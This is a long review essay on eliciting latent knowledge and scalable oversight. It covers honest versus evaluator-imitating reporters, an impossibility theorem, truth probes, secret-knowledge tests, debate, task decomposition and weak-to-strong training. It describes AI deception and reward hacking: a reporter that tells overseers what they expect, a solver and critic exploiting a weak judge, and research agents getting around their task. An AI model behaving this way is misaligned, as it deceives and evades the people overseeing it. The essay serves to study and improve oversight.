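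But a reporter could instead simulate an ideally careful onlooker who checks for all hundred flaws. This reporter would answer every training question correctly, then fail when the system tampered with the camera using physics that no person understands. AI assistants could teach the operator more physics, which would allow harder training cases, but the reporter could then simulate a better-educated onlooker. To prevent this failure, the assistants would have to teach people everything relevant that the prediction model had learned. Christiano and colleagues think this could take far more resources than training the model did. As an example, they compare a future version of AlphaFold with a system that can also explain why each protein folds as it does.

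Another remedy is to add a penalty for complexity to the training loss. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world, whereas the direct translator only has to look up a few facts. If both reporters answer equally well, training with the penalty should favour the direct translator.

The translator may become more complex as the prediction model grows, while the human simulator stays the same size. Suppose simulating a person takes 10 million parameters. Translating from a small model that represents "diamond" directly might take 1 million, but translating from a model that tracks individual atoms might take 50 million. The complexity penalty would favor the translator in the first case and the simulator in the second. Good results on small models could therefore be misleading about larger ones.

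Christiano and colleagues rejected a method if they could describe one plausible situation in which it failed. This is a sensible way to look for a method that always works, but it does not show how often the rejected methods would fail. They were less sure about rejecting a penalty on the reporter's computing time, because the translator can reuse work the prediction model has already done. They found a counterexample but could not rule out that carefully chosen training data would overcome it.

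### The impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned part of this argument into a theorem. They describe the training situation with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. Chance variables represent facts about the world, decisions represent the AI's choices, and utilities represent the scores it receives. A variable is observable for a decision-maker if an arrow runs from it to their decision, which means they have that information when they choose. Otherwise it is latent.

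In their main example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Call these measurements $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$. Sunshine, $Y$, affects the measurements, but neither the AI nor its developers observe it:

$$Y \longrightarrow (M_1, M_2, M_3) \longrightarrow D \longrightarrow U.$$

Here $D$ is the AI's answer and $U$ is its score. The developers can check an answer about temperature against the report, but they can't base a score on sunshine they did not see, so there is no arrow from $Y$ to $U$.

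Friedl and colleagues distinguish two properties of an answer. It is truthful if it is true, so that $D = Y$. It is honest if it is the value that the AI considers most probable given what it has observed:

$$D = \arg\max_{y}\ \Pr\nolimits_{\text{AI}}(Y = y \mid \text{observations}).$$

A football referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time can be honest on every call and still be wrong about once in a hundred. A second referee has perfect linesmen but mistakenly believes that someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct report and makes a false call, though he is honest too.

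Suppose an evaluator, either a person or a program, now grades the AI's answers about sunshine. The evaluator makes its own best guess, $E$, and gives one point if $D = E$ and none otherwise. It guesses "sunny" whenever the rain gauge is dry, and this is correct in every training report, so the feedback in training is perfect. Later the gauge jams and always reads zero. The AI learns of the fault and infers from the temperature and wind that it is probably raining, but the evaluator doesn't know about the fault and still guesses "sunny".

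The proof compares two goals, giving the most probable answer and matching the evaluator. During training, the evaluator's guess is always the most probable answer, so an AI that achieves either goal perfectly also achieves the other. An AI that always matches the evaluator therefore gets full marks in training, and a training method that could produce any AI with full marks could produce this one. When the gauge jams, this AI dishonestly answers "sunny" while considering rain more likely, so the method cannot guarantee honesty.

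### How much does the theorem rule out?

Showing that a training method cannot guarantee honesty is much weaker than showing that it will fail. The theorem assumes that the method is indifferent between all AIs that perform optimally in training, which Friedl and colleagues define to mean that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. Given that assumption, most of what remains to be proved is that at least one of those AIs is dishonest.

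In practice, gradient descent (the usual way of adjusting a network's weights) finds some solutions much more easily than others, and what the network has already learned also affects the result. The same kind of argument would show that no finite set of sums can guarantee that a network has learned to add, since it might have learned a rule that departs from addition only for numbers it has not yet seen. This is Goodman's puzzle about green and grue emeralds again, yet networks often generalise as intended. The theorem shows that perfect answers in training are not enough to certify a reporter as honest, but it does not establish how likely dishonesty is. Developers therefore need some further reason to think that training favours honesty.

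Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and that the AI understands which variable each question is about. But a superhuman model might have no single variable that corresponds to "diamond" or "inflammation". Without these assumptions, honesty would be harder to achieve and even harder to define.

They prove a more damaging result for evaluators who make mistakes during training. If the AI can learn to predict the mistakes, every AI with the best possible score is dishonest. For example, if 2% of the labels are predictably wrong, an honest AI that knows all the answers scores 98%, while one that imitates the evaluator can score 100%. A real network may never learn to predict those mistakes, especially if they follow a complicated pattern. Developers could also leave doubtful questions out of training, but those probably most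 resemble the questions they eventually want to ask.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried telling the model about the evaluator's flaws. They added a description of the evaluator to each training example, then asked the trained model for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. In one experiment, a language model judged whether a user's sum was correct. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong sum and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for accepting it, depending on how gullible the evaluator was. After training, the researchers described an evaluator who was not gullible at all. The models then accepted 21.6% of wrong sums on average, compared with 47.9% for models trained without descriptions.

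Three of the nine training runs failed to overcome the model's habit of agreeing with users. The task was also easier than ELK, because rejecting a wrong sum earned more reward than accepting it whenever the evaluator's gullibility was below 1. The models had therefore practised answering honestly for some evaluators during training, whereas in ELK nobody can supply an evaluator who gets the hard cases right.

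### Probes for truth

The theorem covers training methods that depend only on behaviour. Another possibility is to look for the answer in the model's activations. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe to do this without labels.

They turned each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded the model's activations for both. They then subtracted the average activations for all "Yes" statements and all "No" statements, so that the probe could not simply detect the last word. If the probe gives the two statements probabilities $p^{+}$ and $p^{-}$ of being true, training minimises the average of

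$$\big[p^{+} - (1 - p^{-})\big]^2 + \min(p^{+}, p^{-})^2 .$$

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalizes a probe that assigns 0.5 to everything. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$, compared with 0.25 if both are 0.5.

Across five language models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and probes trained with correct labels reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS was evidently detecting something other than the answer the model was about to give.

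The evaluation of CCS relied a little on labels. The loss doesn't determine which group of answers is true, so Burns and colleagues used labels to calculate accuracy both ways and reported the higher result. They suggest that statements joined with "and" could in principle be used to identify the true group without labels.

The more serious objection is that many properties besides truth are consistent. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can achieve a perfect loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question. For example, let $h$ be 1 if a question has an even number of words and 0 otherwise, and suppose a probe gives $p^{+} = h$ and $p^{-} = 1 - h$. The two always add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are 0 even though the probe only tracks whether the word count is even.

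This result, like the theorem about honesty, proves only that a bad solution exists, so Farquhar and colleagues tested whether training finds one. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. CCS and two other unsupervised methods were then no better than chance at telling whether a review was positive, and many of the CCS probes identified the added word perfectly. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

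Another experiment came closer to the human simulator. The prompt showed that Alice classified texts correctly unless they were about companies, which she got wrong because she disliked capitalism. It did not give her opinion of the text being classified. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answers about companies, while doing well on other topics. The other methods were mostly accurate here, so the problem is not inevitable. But Farquhar and colleagues expect better consistency tests to have it too. To predict what different people write, a language model has to represent what they believe, and a person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

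Probes trained with labels on simple facts can fail on other kinds of statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes in a model's early layers separated true from false statements almost perfectly, but gave reversed answers when the statements contained "not". Probes in the middle layers did not have this problem. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes achieved AUCs above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on and transferred well between several kinds of factual statements. The same probes failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear.

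*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) identifies one cause, which closely resembles the problem of the two reporters. If every training example asks the model for the correct answer, then "this is true" and "this is the answer the task calls for" always get the same label, so a probe can learn either. Researchers can separate the two by including tasks that call for a false answer, but only for questions whose true answers they know.

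Some evidence suggests that models represent truth separately from what people believe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examines false statements that people of an earlier era accepted, and finds that the direction distinguishing them from other falsehoods is nearly at right angles to the direction for truth. The paper also warns that its truth probes may be tracking how coherent or likely a statement is rather than what the model believes. Such a probe could label a false claim about heart disease as true because the claim is plausible, which is also why a cardiologist could believe it.

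### Unsupervised elicitation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used a richer test than consistency between two statements. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for a set of labels $y_i$ for the examples $x_i$ that maximises

$$\alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}) - \text{number of contradictions},$$

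where $P$ is the language model's own probability and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that the labels follow one concept. The second helps to prevent useless solutions such as labelling everything "true". The researchers then train the model on the labels it has produced.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on correct labels |
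|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | – | 79.7% | 80.5% |

TruthfulQA's questions cover common misconceptions, so a method that had merely found popular opinion would do badly. But well-informed people know the correct answers, and a method that had found their opinion would do about as well as one that had found the truth. The blog task provides better evidence because five human annotators were right only about 60% of the time, and imitating their guesses could not have produced 80% accuracy. Still, people often state the attribute it tests in their writing, so the model could have learned to associate that attribute with style.

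Wen and colleagues also built a task that ICM should fail. Without telling the model, they defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing. The method can only find concepts that are already salient to the model, meaning ones it readily uses to organise the examples. If "damages the heart" is less salient than "looks like a scan from a heart centre", the most coherent labels may sort the scans by hospital.

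Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this danger in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Their methods included CCS, probes trained on easier questions, and a method that uses less compute than ICM but had produced labels of similar accuracy. They did not run ICM itself. They added a note to maths problems saying that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation or a change of tense had much smaller effects, probably because they stood out less. When the researchers asked which political statements were factually correct, the labels from nearly all the methods matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

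Imbalanced data also caused problems. Researchers who look for malicious computer commands will usually have mostly safe examples. When at least 99% of the examples were safe, only a probe trained separately on easy labelled questions exceeded an AUC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 in a large model but only 0.67 in a smaller one. The methods also did badly when the researchers mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer, assigning about as much confidence to the opinions as to the maths. Combining several methods helped only in some cases.

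Canavan and colleagues could see these failures because they had the correct labels. Without the correct labels, a coherent set of labels for political leaning would look as good as a coherent set for truth.

### Models with known hidden knowledge

Researchers can also test elicitation methods on models that they know are hiding something. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying they knew it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective methods had the model continue a prepared text instead of answering a direct question.

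When researchers plant a fact in a model, the model may hide it in a simpler way than it would hide a fact it had learned by itself. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) therefore used existing models that Chinese developers had trained to suppress politically sensitive information. Their 90 test questions covered subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models often gave false answers but occasionally correct ones, which is good evidence that they had the information.

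Several general methods made the models more truthful, including further training on honest answers about unrelated subjects, but none eliminated false answers. Detecting false answers was easier. When asked to judge its own responses, a censored model did nearly as well as an uncensored one. Probes trained on unrelated facts had similar accuracy and used less compute.

These results are encouraging for getting a model to stop concealing something that people already know. They are weaker evidence about ELK, because a well-informed person would also give the true answer here, so a human simulator that imitated a historian would pass the test. To tell the two reporters apart, researchers need cases where the model is right, people are wrong, and someone can still find out the answer.

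Researchers could test this with chess endgames. They could train a reporter on a strong engine's activations, using only positions that amateurs judge correctly, then test it on positions that amateurs misjudge but a tablebase can settle. A direct translator would follow the engine's evaluation, while a human simulator would repeat the amateurs' mistakes. Success would show that the training method had favoured direct translation in chess. The method would be less certain to do so for a model of the human heart, where the concepts are vaguer and nothing obviously corresponds to the engine's evaluation.

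### An honest answer can be false

Suppose someone solved ELK and could attach a direct translator to any model. The translator would accurately report what the model had learned, even if it was false. It would have reported that the ring was safe when attached to the version of KataGo that lost to the ring attack. With the heart network, it would report that mottled fat is an early sign of heart failure, even if the mottling came from the scanners.

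Friedl and colleagues prove that honest answers are always true if the AI's observations contain enough information to determine the answer and the AI is capable enough to use it. If the scans don't contain enough information to tell disease from scanner settings, making the network more capable won't help. People who can't check the answer often can't check whether the observations contain enough information either.

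Their definition of honesty also leaves out how confident the model is. Suppose a model gives inflammation a 40% chance of causing the mottling, calcium deposits 35% and scanner settings 25%. Under this definition, the honest answer is "inflammation", even though the model gives that answer a 60% chance of being wrong. A reporter that gave all three probabilities would be more useful, but people would still need to know whether the answers the model gives a 40% chance are correct about 40% of the time. They can measure this only on questions that someone can eventually answer.

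A direct translator would still make model errors easier to find, because people could ask follow-up questions. They could ask the heart network whether the mottled scans came from particular machines, and if the answer was yes, they would know to test the claim with other scanners. But if the network had never learned to distinguish a sharper image from diseased fat, the translator would have nothing to report about the difference.

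## How can people oversee a model whose claims they cannot check directly?

Even an honest reporter would repeat the model's mistakes, so people still need ways to judge its claims. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise systems whose work they cannot judge unaided. Researchers developed most of these methods for training models, but people could also use them to examine a single claim, such as the one about mottled fat.

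### Tests with hidden answers

If nobody knows the right answers, an oversight method can fail without anyone noticing. Researchers therefore first test it on questions that experts can answer but the overseers cannot. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, called sandwiching because the model sits between a non-expert and an expert. The non-expert uses the method to supervise the model, and the expert, who takes no part in the supervision, provides the standard for comparison.

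For the heart network, medical students could judge a hundred claims about scans that cardiologists have already settled. Suppose the students get 60% right unaided and 81% right with the method, and the cardiologists get 95%. A common way to score the method is

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{assisted} - \text{unaided}}{\text{expert} - \text{unaided}} = \frac{81-60}{95-60} = 0.6 .$$

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) suggests another source of hidden answers, research completed after the model's training data ends. Either way, the test evaluates the method, not any new claim. A method that fails with medical students is unlikely to work for cardiologists facing something no one understands, but one that passes the test might still fail beyond the experts' own knowledge.

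### Debate between models

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The judge may then only have to settle the point the debaters disagree on. If one model argued that mottled fat is a sign of disease, the other could reply that nearly all the mottled scans came from three scanners, and the judge could look that up.

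Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this on little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. For comparison, other judges questioned a single model that argued for one answer, which could be the false one. The researchers arranged for about half of the human judges to begin with a false belief about the general topic.

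| Judges | Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | One-sided advice | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gain for individual people is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks. The percentages correspond to 38 correct answers from 92 judges before the debate and 53 after it. The final score has an approximate 95% interval of 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. These judges had also started below 50%, so a debate that merely made them doubt their first answer would have raised their score. The people who received one-sided advice had started at 51%, so doubt alone would not have raised theirs. The final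 score was about 9 points higher with debate than with one-sided advice, with an interval from −6 to 24.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation of why the results vary for AI judges. One model proposed answers to programming and logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising errors, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better at recognising errors, and judges did much less checking of their own once they had a critic's opinion to summarise. A single critique produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. The explanation is still a hypothesis because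 it rests on only five pairings.

Training makes the judge's job harder, because the models can learn what it gets wrong. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a Gemini model to solve maths problems, using a weaker, fixed model to judge whether each solution was right. Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The researchers then trained the same model to act as the critic too. The solver's reward was the share $r$ of the judge's votes that favoured the solution, and the critic's reward was $1-r$.

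With the critic, the judge remained accurate for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when trained on the correct answers, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference between the latter two. Accuracy then stayed near its peak, which is more useful than the higher peak itself because developers who lack the correct answers cannot tell when accuracy has started to fall and would not know when to stop training.

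The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every time, apparently because the judge favoured long answers. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a short limit can keep a critic from explaining a valid objection.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) raises a more basic objection. It argues that a superhuman model's advantage is more likely to come from facts about the world that people have not learned than from better computation. Theories of debate usually assume that the advantage is computation, so that a long argument exists and the judge can check one step of it. If the heart network's evidence is a faint regularity across a million scans, there may be no single step for a judge to check. People could still learn from a debate which scanners to test, but they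 would have to run the test.

### Breaking a claim into checkable parts

Another approach is to divide a hard question into easier ones, have people answer or check those, and combine the results. The claim about mottled fat might become three questions. Do the mottled scans come from particular machines? Does the pattern appear at new hospitals? Do patients with the pattern develop heart failure more often than others of the same age?

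Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried this on questions about which GPT-5-mini was least confident. The model split each question into about nine parts, answered them, and passed the parts it was unsure of to human non-experts. It then combined all the answers. Accuracy rose by 10 points on questions that required searching for facts, 25 on questions about long texts, and 18 on a collection of very hard academic questions. It did not change on tests of whether an AI was being deceptive, and fell by 41.7 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. These figures come from small samples, including only about 15 questions from GPQA Diamond.

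The gain on long texts is weak evidence about human oversight, because the model passed only 0.5% of those parts to people. Most of the improvement probably came from the model working through its own list. The deception tests failed for a more worrying reason. When given a suspicious conversation about gardening, the model wrote questions about gardening and didn't ask anyone whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. People can check every part correctly and still miss the problem if the model chose the wrong parts. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) treats it as an open question which tasks can be divided into parts that still address what the overseers wanted to know.

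A stricter version limits how much the model can gain by steering. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person accepts a claim only if it passes a series of checks, each with a known upper limit on how often it passes a false claim. Suppose that limit is 10%, and people carry out a check wrongly at most 5% of the time. A false claim then survives one check with a probability of at most 15%, and three checks with a probability of at most

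$$0.15^3 \approx 0.003 .$$

The limits have to hold whatever happened earlier in the conversation, because the model's answers influence which check comes next. People can prove such limits for arithmetic, but for a claim about heart disease they would have to estimate them from cases with known answers.

Errors can also arise when the answers to the parts of a question are combined. Bowkis and colleagues discuss a safety assessment that relies on ten papers that all share an untested assumption. If that assumption is false, all ten can be wrong. They conclude that existing methods for dividing up a question don't include a good way to combine uncertain answers whose errors are related.

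### Training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels

In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from examples labeled by a weaker model, which stands in for people and makes mistakes. Researchers hope that the strong model already has the right concept and that the flawed labels are enough to pick it out.

Whether this works depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. Suppose a junior radiologist labels 10,000 scans for mottling and gets 20% wrong. If her errors are random, a strong model can learn the pattern behind the labels and become more accurate than she is. If she always mistakes a certain harmless vessel for mottling, the model will learn that error as part of the pattern. *Trust Functions* (2026) reviews theoretical work showing that students inherit systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data allows them to be corrected. The problem can get worse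 on unfamiliar data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that simple versions of the method often left the strong model less accurate than its supervisors on such data.

The best recent result came from AI agents that searched for better training methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), a language model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised a student with 4 billion in predicting which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two researchers spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between the supervisor and a student trained on correct labels. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

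Some of their methods chose which of the supervisor's labels to trust. One kept only the half of the examples whose labels best fitted how the student already organised the data, for instance because similar examples had the same label. This removes scattered errors, but it could miss a systematic error because similar examples would share it.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap on maths and 47% on programming. When the researchers tried one of the top methods in Anthropic's own training system, with Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. Some agents also found ways around the task. On the maths problems, one told the student to ignore its supervisor and pick the most common answer, which was usually right. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries.

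The 97% also depended on information that would be missing in real use. The agents could submit unlimited predictions to a server that scored them against the correct answers. They never saw the answers, but they used the scores to choose between methods. Nobody could build such a server for a sign of heart failure that no doctor knows.

The training method also does not show which is right when the student and the supervisor disagree about a particular claim, such as when the network labels a scan mottled and the radiologist says it is clear. Researchers could measure how often the student is right in such disagreements on cases that senior specialists have settled, but they would then have to decide whether the new case is similar enough to those for the result to apply.

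### From checkable claims to uncheckable ones

All of these methods therefore raise the question of when success on claims people can check justifies trust in claims they cannot. Suppose claims come in several types, and let $r(t)$ be the share of true claims among those of type $t$ that a method accepts. If $p(t)$ is the share of accepted checkable claims that belong to type $t$, and $q(t)$ is the same share for uncheckable claims, the overall accuracies are

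$$A_{\text{checkable}} = \sum_t p(t)\,r(t), \qquad A_{\text{uncheckable}} = \sum_t q(t)\,r(t).$$

Suppose a method is right about 95% of claims about visible features of a scan and 60% of claims about features people cannot see. If 90% of the checkable claims are about visible features, the measured accuracy is 91.5%. If only 20% of the uncheckable claims are about visible features, the accuracy on those claims is 67%. Researchers can correct for the different mixture if they know the types and have enough checkable examples of each, but not for a type that never appears among the checkable claims. The formulas also assume that $r(t)$ is the same in both groups, and this assumption is the most likely to fail.

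A method that works on questions people can check might fail on other questions, because people's opinions and the truth mostly coincide on the checkable ones, so a method that follows opinion will look accurate. This weakness underlies the impossibility theorem for eliciting latent knowledge. The experiments by Canavan and colleagues add two more differences. Uncheckable claims may be far less evenly divided between true and false, and some may have no definite answer. Such methods also sometimes have to generalise a long way. One of the probes in these experiments learned only from statements about which of two numbers was larger, but was meant to recognise true statements in general.

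Training can create a difference even if there was none at first. A model that learns from human approval loses the mistakes that reviewers notice and keeps the ones they miss. Its measured error rate can therefore fall while its rate of unnoticed errors stays the same or rises. Rewards that a program can check do not always solve this. In experiments with small models, *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) finds that some of these rewards teach a model to make claims it cannot support.

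Models that perform better on checkable work also do not necessarily make more careful claims. *K-Bench* (2026) gave models requests from real scientific work and recorded how often their answers claimed more than the evidence supported. The rates ranged from 6.4% to 68.2%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna had almost the same overall score, but Opus 5 overclaimed in 32.6% of assessments and Luna in 9.7%.

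People have the strongest grounds for extending trust in a method from claims they can check to claims they can't when they understand why it works and the reason applies to both. Early telescope users could look at a distant building, then walk over to check what they had seen. To trust what they saw of Jupiter's moons, they needed a reason to think that lenses treat light from a planet and a building in the same way. People have a similar reason to trust Lean's kernel, which applies the same rules to a proof whether or not anyone already knows the theorem. Nobody has an equally good explanation of why debate or weak-to-strong training should work on unfamiliar questions.

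Researchers can still look for the point where a method begins to fail. They could develop it on claims that students can check, then test it on claims that only a specialist can check, and finally on claims that take a five-year study to check. A steady fall in accuracy would be a warning, while stable accuracy would give some reason to trust the method on claims slightly harder to check than the last group. If the claims of interest are difficult but possible to check, it is better to audit a random sample of them, because researchers then don't have to assume that those claims resemble the ones used for testing.

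### Microscope AI and imitative generalisation

People might avoid some of these problems by never letting the model act. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger describes a proposal called microscope AI. Developers train a model to predict something, study its internal workings to find out what it has learned, and use that knowledge themselves instead of deploying the model. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts did this on a small scale.

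Microscope AI is attractive because a model trained only to predict has no obvious reason to consider how people will react to what they find inside it, so it is less likely to mislead them on purpose. But the model can still be wrong. Someone who used perfect interpretability tools to learn KataGo's judgement of rings, and then played by it, would lose the same games. Doctors who treated mottled fat would likewise act on the network's error. Microscope AI also requires tools good enough to recover most of what makes a model useful, and a person who has learned a few of AlphaZero's ideas still plays far worse than AlphaZero.

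Imitative generalisation addresses the checking more directly. Christiano outlined the idea in 2020 under the name "learning the prior", and Beth Barnes developed it further. Instead of training a network to predict outcomes directly, developers search for a written body of knowledge $z$ that helps people to predict them:

$$z^{*} = \arg\max_z \Big[\log P_H(z) + \sum_i \log P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z)\Big].$$

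Here $P_H(z)$ is how plausible people find the text, and $P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z)$ is the probability they give to the actual outcome $y_i$ of case $x_i$ after reading it. People then use the best text to predict the outcomes of new cases, so human judgement determines how the knowledge is applied to them, rather than whatever rule a network happened to learn.

Take two candidate texts. One says that mottled fat is an early sign of heart failure, and the other says that a scanner setting common in heart centres makes fat look mottled. Both fit the data from the original twelve hospitals, so people would choose whichever sounded more plausible, which is a poor way to judge a discovery. Now add 100 patients from other hospitals. If readers of the scanner explanation typically give the actual outcomes a probability of 0.8, and readers of the other text give them 0.7, the new data favour the scanner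 explanation by a factor of

$$(0.8/0.7)^{100} \approx 630{,}000 .$$

That would outweigh almost any first impression. But the method can only distinguish between texts that lead to different predictions on the available data, so it would not have helped with the staircase lamp. Writing down what a superhuman model knows might also produce more text than anyone could read before each prediction, so the proposal uses other models to imitate how people would judge the text. Someone has to check those models, perhaps by debate or by dividing the text into parts.

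### The human examiner

Each method eventually relies on a person's judgement, and the quality of that judgement varies. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The people who reviewed the results were unusually well placed to judge them, because they had written the papers and spent months on the same questions.

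The agents did all the engineering themselves, and the authors firmly rejected both papers. In one, the agent tested six statistics of its own design, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal was available inside the model. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". A hurried reader could miss the error because each experiment was real and the write-up was full of careful qualifications.

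AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same flaws, including this one, but they listed the serious flaws among many minor ones. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats. The agents' built-in reviewer rejected every draft, but both papers were bad. Without a good paper for comparison, it is unclear whether that reviewer could tell good papers from bad ones. The study covers only two questions, and the human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher.

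Few AI-generated claims will be checked by someone who has already spent months on the question. In *AI for Auto-Research*, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe one system that writes papers for about $15 each and another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. They find that AI produces plausible research faster than anyone can verify it, and that fluent writing can hide unsupported claims.

A fluent explanation can also make people overestimate how well they understand a subject. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people rated their understanding of everyday devices, such as zips and locks, lower after trying to explain how they work. A clear explanation from a model could produce the same false confidence, because following each sentence feels much like understanding the subject. A cardiologist could test herself by using the explanation to predict which new patients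 will have mottled fat before seeing their scans. If she predicts no better than she did before reading the explanation, she hasn't learned to use it, even if she can repeat it.

Help from a model is least useful when the model is wrong, which is when people need it most. In another part of their study, Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model answered correctly but only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain could easily be chance. People tended to settle on the first answer even when the second was right.

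### Must a useful discovery be intelligible?

The examiner may also face claims that no explanation would make clear. In *The Legibility Problem* (2026), Carter argues that scientific AI systems may develop concepts that do not correspond to human ones, and that real breakthroughs may require this. Chess players already follow engine moves they cannot explain. Carter expects the gap to widen as AI systems begin to work mainly with one another, and worries that valuable discoveries will be lost among results that no institution can interpret. He proposes new archives for AI findings and systems that specialise in explaining them.

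Carter's own examples suggest that people need to understand less than this might imply. Metformin has treated diabetes for more than 70 years, although scientists still do not fully know how it works. Doctors need to know whom to give it to, at what dose, and what should happen to the patient's blood sugar. They have to be able to understand those instructions and predictions, but trials can test them without anyone knowing the mechanism. The same would be true of a drug that a network proposed for reasons no one could follow, though it might fail unpredictably, as the British navy's lemon cure for scurvy did.

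Chess engines earned trust in a similar way, by winning games whose results anyone could see. Scientific claims do not always have such a visible result. If a model's discovery is a new concept, someone has to connect that concept to a measurement before anyone can test it. A system that translates the concept for people could make this connection, but its translation might also be unfaithful to the model, so people would have to test the predictions that follow from it. If a claim leads to no prediction that people can state and test by observation, neither a translator nor a debate can confirm it.
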